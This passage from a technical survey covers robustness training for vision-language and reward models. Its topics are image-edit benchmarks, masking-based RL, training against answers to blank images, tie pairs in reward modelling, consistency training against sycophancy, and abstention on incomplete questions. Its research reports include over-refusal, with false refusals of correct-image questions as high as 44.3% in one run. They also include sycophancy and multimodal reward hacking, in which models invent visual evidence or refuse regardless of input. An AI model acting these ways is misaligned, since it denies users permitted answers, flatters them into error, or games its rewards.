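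### VisualFLIP: changing the evidence

A model can pass a test that masks the evidence and still misread the evidence when it is there. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit changes the correct answer. For example, the edit may change a weight label from 8 kg to 4 kg, add an object that the model has to count, or turn a mirror that reflects a laser beam. A model that gives the same answer to both images shows the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described.

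Zhu and colleagues report two measures. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate covers only pairs with at least one correct answer, and is the share of these in which the model gives the same answer twice. If a model gets at least one image right in 40 pairs and repeats its answer in 20 of them, its collapse rate is 50%. They tested 24 models in May 2026, including these:

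| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.5 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |

Stronger models usually collapse less, but a low collapse rate doesn't guarantee high pair accuracy. Kimi K2.6 almost never repeated an answer and still failed most pairs. This may be partly because a response that runs out of space counts as wrong but never as a repeat, which lowers the collapse rate. Learning to use image tools, such as zooming in, made little difference for five models based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Their pair accuracy ranged from 7.1% to 10.6%, and their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%.

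A model could also get a low collapse rate by changing its answers at random. Zhu and colleagues therefore made edits of the same size in irrelevant parts of the images. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 81% and 40%, which means many of its changes were unrelated to the evidence.

Showing both images in one conversation made some models much worse. Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% when it saw the images separately to 49.3%. It kept its first answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% with separate images. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results hardly changed.

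### Masking only the decisive region

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues test a training method called grounded masking reinforcement learning (GMRL). Unlike PAPO, which masks random squares, GMRL masks only the object that determines the answer, by mixing its pixels equally with random noise. It then sums the KL divergence over all tokens in each response.

GMRL turns this total into a small bonus. It ranks the eight responses to a question by their divergence and adds between −0.10 and +0.10 to their rewards. A correct response receives at least 0.90 and a wrong one at most 0.10, so the bonus can never make a wrong response score higher than a correct one. Among wrong responses, it gives higher rewards to those that depend more on the image, but a response that already has the highest divergence gains nothing by increasing it further.

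Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 10,000 examples with boxes around the relevant objects. Each cell in the table gives pair accuracy followed by the collapse rate. The averages weight each category equally.

| Type of edit | Untrained | GRPO | GMRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 3.4 / 45.2 | 6.7 / 43.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 |
| Attribute, such as colour or a label | 12.8 / 61.2 | 16.4 / 50.4 | 17.8 / 45.3 |
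| Position | 6.7 / 53.6 | 10.2 / 50.3 | 12.2 / 49.8 |
| Logical rule | 11.0 / 35.2 | 15.4 / 32.6 | 14.4 / 32.9 |
| Average | 8.5 / 48.8 | 12.2 / 44.1 | 13.7 / 42.6 |

Most of the improvement in collapse rate came from GRPO, which rewards only correct answers. GMRL lowered the collapse rate most for attributes, where the evidence usually fits in one box. It did slightly worse than GRPO on logical rules, which a box around an object doesn't cover.

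The experiment used one model and one random seed, and the average advantage in pair accuracy is only 1.5 points, so another run could give a different result. In a separate test, GRPO did better with one attempt per question, while GMRL did better with 16, solving 82.56% compared with GRPO's 79.65%. The experiment did not test random boxes, and random masks beat object masks in PAPO, so it is unclear whether the gain came from covering the decisive region.

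A response can also depend too much on the image, for instance by describing it at length without addressing the question. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores each response once with a blank image and once with the question masked. A response earns a high reward only if both changes make it much less probable and the model is confident in it with the original input. The method measures dependence on each input by averaging over the half of the tokens that depend on it least, so a few strongly dependent words aren't enough to earn a high reward.

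### Training models to say that the image is missing

The relative demand doesn't specify what a model should say when it has no evidence. Ahmed and colleagues measured what they call the mirage rate, which is how often a model answers as though a blank or unrelated image supported the question. In one experiment, they trained a model to make the correct answer more probable with the right image than with wrong ones, using the answer's probability with a blank image as the baseline. The mirage rate barely changed. The baseline is the same for every candidate image, so it cancels out of the loss, and training never affects what the model says about a blank image.

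Free text does allow an absolute target, a sentence declining to answer. TIDE first trains the connection between the image network and the language model to match questions with the right images. It then trains the language model on four versions of each question. The target is the ordinary answer when the image is correct, and a sentence declining to answer when the image is blank, wrong but of the same kind, or of a different kind.

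The first stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. Both stages together lowered the rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

The next table shows which examples mattered when Ahmed and colleagues used only the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. False refusals are refusals to answer when the image is correct.

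| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | Mirages, image of a different kind | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

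Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images made mirages almost universal. Adding blank images taught the model to recognize blank images and little else, much as a classifier can learn to detect a grey patch. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images also failed to solve the problem. The model needed examples in which the question stayed the same but the image no longer supported an answer.

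The main drawback is false refusals, where the model refuses to answer even though the image is correct. Across four runs of the full method on the same model, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. In one run on a different model, InternVL3 8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of questions with correct images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The mirage rates are probably too high, because the AI judge that measured them found more mirages than people did.

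Detecting mirages afterwards is an alternative to retraining. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations can be used to detect whether it would give a similar answer without the image. When Ahmed and colleagues used these probes to block answers, 13.1% of the invalid inputs still produced mirages, compared with 6.4% after the second stage of TIDE. Accuracy on correct images was 39.4% with the probes and 50.6% with TIDE, partly because a detector can only discard answers.

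Reinforcement learning could also reward refusals, but *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imperfect rewards can lead models to refuse regardless of what the image shows. Other models learned to invent visual evidence or to fill a required format with keywords.

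## Language models and reward models: ties, missing information and irrelevant wording

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, an answer *A* to a question *q* gets a score *r*(*q*, *A*), and the gap between two scores determines the prediction:

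$$P(A_1\text{ is better}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = r(q,A_1)-r(q,A_2)$$

With two possible outcomes, the maximum-entropy prediction is a tie, with probability 0.5 for each answer. The model predicts a tie exactly when the two scores are equal. Training on a tie label therefore pushes the prediction toward maximum uncertainty and makes the score more invariant to the differences between the two answers.

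Reward models often use length and format as shortcuts. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate by always picking the longer one. In the paper's training data, about 60% of the preferred answers were longer.

### Ties from mismatched questions

To break this link, Liu and colleagues reused answers to other questions. They combined each question's own two answers with the four answers to two randomly chosen questions, which gave 14 new pairs per question. In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the question and is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the question, and the pair is labeled a tie. Swapping the question removes the evidence that should decide the comparison, much as masking removes the bird, but leaves the answers' length and format unchanged.

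Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its prediction was at least 0.2 from the target, so a tie stayed only if the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.7. The training set grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that length and format matter less in mathematics and code, which could explain a small gain in reasoning but not a loss.

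Training with the new reward model also produced a better chatbot. Its answers averaged 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, its win rate was 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the other chatbot.

The ties contributed little to this result. Without them, the win rate was 51.73% and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, was slightly higher (8.44 out of 10, compared with 8.31). Most of the gain came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. A reward model may be able to score the ties correctly by detecting that neither answer fits the question, just as a classifier can satisfy the uncertainty objective by detecting a grey patch. The reward model could then still favor longer answers whenever the answers are relevant.

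To test the full method on relevant answers, Liu and colleagues gave the models a shortcut to learn by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. Each reward model then picked the best of 8 or 64 answers to new questions. Some of these answers began with the phrase, and the ordinary model favoured them more than the robust model did.

### Pairs that change a quality that matters

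Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, added pairs that differ in one important quality. Their method, Crome, builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and changes as little else as possible. The better version wins.
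3. The method attaches both the original and the rewritten pairs to unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Nobody has to list the shortcuts in advance. The loss for a pair with a winner is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss for a tie splits the label equally:

$$L_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr] = \log 2+\mathrm{KL}(U,p)$$

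This equals the two-class uncertainty objective plus a constant. Srivastava and colleagues give both losses equal weight. Their published formula subtracts the tie loss, which would push tied scores apart. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because they describe the term as bringing the scores together.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is long, neatly formatted and correct (ten minutes), and the other is short and wrong (two minutes). A reward model gives the first answer 2 points for its length and 1 for being correct, so that answer scores 3 points higher than the other. The loss is 0.049 and the gradient on the gap is 0.047, so this pair does little to correct the model's reliance on length.

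If the same two answers are attached to a question about the capital of Peru, neither is correct, but the long one still leads by 2. The tie loss is 1.127, well above its minimum of 0.693, and the gradient of 0.381 lowers the reward for length. Once that reward reaches zero, the gap on the egg question is only 1. The loss is then 0.313 and the gradient 0.269, so training increases the reward for being correct. A rewritten pair of long answers that differ only in the boiling time has this larger gradient from the start.

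The next table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues trained each method on the same original preference data and tested both Bradley–Terry models and pairwise models, which read the two answers together.

| Base model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
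| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 |

Crome's advantage over RRM was largest on safety questions, at 6 to 12 points. On difficult chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons. Some of the advantage depends on the model that generates the new answers. With Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM on the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

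Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making ties, and every version with ties did better than the rewritten pairs alone. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of RewardBench examples but keeps their meaning, the best ties came from having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content but keep its original style, with the question unchanged. A reward model can't satisfy these ties by detecting a mismatched question, which may explain their advantage. However, the rewrite may not fully match the better answer's content, and the tie label then trains the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

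### Which ties are worth using

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study ties for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs using scores from the model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. As with KL(*U*, *p*) in general, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the uniform one, here σ(Δ) − ½. A tie therefore has no effect on training if the model already scores both responses equally, and a very large score gap has only slightly more effect than a moderately large one.

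Moya and colleagues prove that, if ties are chosen using only the scores, choosing those with the largest gaps gives the greatest expected reduction in reliance on irrelevant features. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about how the two answers differ. In their experiments, this selection reduced the reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. The guarantee holds only on average. A single tie can increase the reliance, because the rest of the training data affects how the model adjusts its other weights.

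### Giving the same answer whatever the user thinks

Chatbots often agree with a user's mistaken opinion, a fault called sycophancy. If a model answers a question correctly but changes its answer when the user adds "I think it's B", the user's opinion is an irrelevant feature that changed the prediction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of training models to ignore such cues. Let *x* be the plain question and *x′* the same question with the user's opinion added.

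The first method matches outputs. The original model writes an answer *y* to the plain question, and training then makes that answer more probable for the altered one:

$$L_{\mathrm{output}} = -\log p(y\mid x')$$

This is a consistency loss with a fixed target. The second method matches the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token:

$$L_{\mathrm{act}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,l}\,\bigl\lVert h_{t,l}(x')-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

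Here *h* is the activation at token *t* and layer *l*, and $h^0$ is the same activation in the original model. Irpan and colleagues compared activations only at the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because matching every position made training unstable.

Before training for this, they tested whether it could work. They copied the activations for the plain question into the model while it read the altered one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations from a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

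They trained on questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a different set of questions covering many school and university subjects. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the plain questions. The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched | Accuracy: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
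|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods worked well on the four Gemma models, and accuracy fell clearly only when Irpan and colleagues matched activations in the smallest one. Both worked less well on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model. Matching outputs reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points and accuracy by 1.2 points. Matching activations had no clear effect on sycophancy and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

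The source of the target answers mattered more than the choice between these methods. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It then avoided the user's suggestion 81.4% of the time, less often than before training.

A later experiment leaves it unclear how much of the benefit comes from consistency. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained models on conversations in which the user kept rejecting the answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy. Ordinary instruction tuning improved the results by 9 points and matching outputs improved them by 5.8, while matching activations made almost no difference. The experiment tested transfer from one kind of cue to another, so it doesn't contradict the gains on the cue used in training. But it shows that consistency training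 should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning, much as masks are compared with random supervision.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows that the training can also make a model's existing faults worse, because the target answers come from the model itself. Irpan and colleagues warn of the same risk, and of models learning to ignore too much. In their sycophancy data the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring every suggestion, even one from a well-informed user. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) names this limit in its title. Teaching a model which suggestions to use would take examples in which the added information should change the answer, like Crome's rewritten pairs for reward models.

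### Questions with a missing premise

If a user asks how long a pump takes to fill a 600-litre tank but doesn't give the pump's rate, a good reply would say that the rate is missing. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, from 20 datasets. They made some of these questions by deleting everything in a mathematics or science problem except its final question, which is the text version of masking the key features. A reply counted as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information.

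Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performing about equally well. Training models to reason at length made them worse at it, even on mathematics, and lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average. When one of these models had more room to reason, its accuracy on complete questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning helps.

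The usual reward explains much of this. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right is worth more than admitting that the question can't be answered. If abstaining earns 0.3 instead, a model maximizes its reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

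In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model with rewards that depend on how it replies to incomplete questions. A reply earns 1.0 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for giving a formula that contains the unknown (for the pump, "600 divided by the rate in litres per minute"), and 0.3 for merely abstaining. It gets −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering, and −1.0 for silently inventing the missing fact. To make the incomplete questions, a language model identifies the facts a solution depends on, then removes or alters one. About 30% of the training questions were incomplete.

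The table compares this method with reinforcement learning on complete questions only, and with training that rewards "I don't know" on incomplete ones. The behaviour score covers 274 incomplete problems and runs from 0 for inventing a fact to 100 for asking for the missing information. The other columns show accuracy on complete mathematics problems, ordered from the easiest set to the hardest.

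| Model and training | Behaviour score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, complete questions only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
| Qwen3 8B, "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Qwen3 8B, graded rewards | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |
| Qwen3 14B, complete questions only | 5.29 | 94.84 | 93.60 | 69.17 |
| Qwen3 14B, "I don't know" | 49.43 | 89.72 | 91.20 | 67.28 |
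| Qwen3 14B, graded rewards | 57.20 | 90.60 | 92.80 | 69.58 |

Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model's behaviour score was 22.81, so training only on complete questions made it worse at recognizing incomplete ones, consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings. The graded rewards raised the score greatly, but a model that always abstained would score 50, so much room for improvement remains. GPT-5, which was also the judge, scored 20.07 without this training. The scoring used the same categories as the training reward, which favours the trained models.

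Learning to abstain lowered accuracy on complete questions, mostly on the easiest problems. With graded rewards, GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.4 points for the 8B model and 4.2 points for the 14B model, while accuracy on the harder sets changed by less than a point. The loss depends heavily on the share of incomplete questions in the training data. In shorter training runs on the 8B model, GSM8K accuracy was 92.49% with 10% incomplete questions, 90.14% with 30% and 82.10% with 50%. The behaviour score at those shares was 28.28, 43.79 and 53.19.

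Other models gave up more answers when trained to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Trust-Align 3B, fine-tuned to abstain, declined 89.3% of the questions it should have, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and refused some that other models answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* found that the three fine-tuned models it tested had only traded answers for refusals, at about the same rate as other models could. One of the three was Abstain-R1, a small model trained to abstain and explain what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that it kept its strong performance on answerable questions, so the outcome seems to depend on the test.

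A separate component can decide when to abstain without changing the model that writes the answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with changing the model's reinforcement learning. They used factual questions that were complete but whose answers the model might not know. The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains for Qwen3 14B. A separately trained selector, which chose which of the model's answers to show, did better than a filter based on the model's calibrated confidence. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, it raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.
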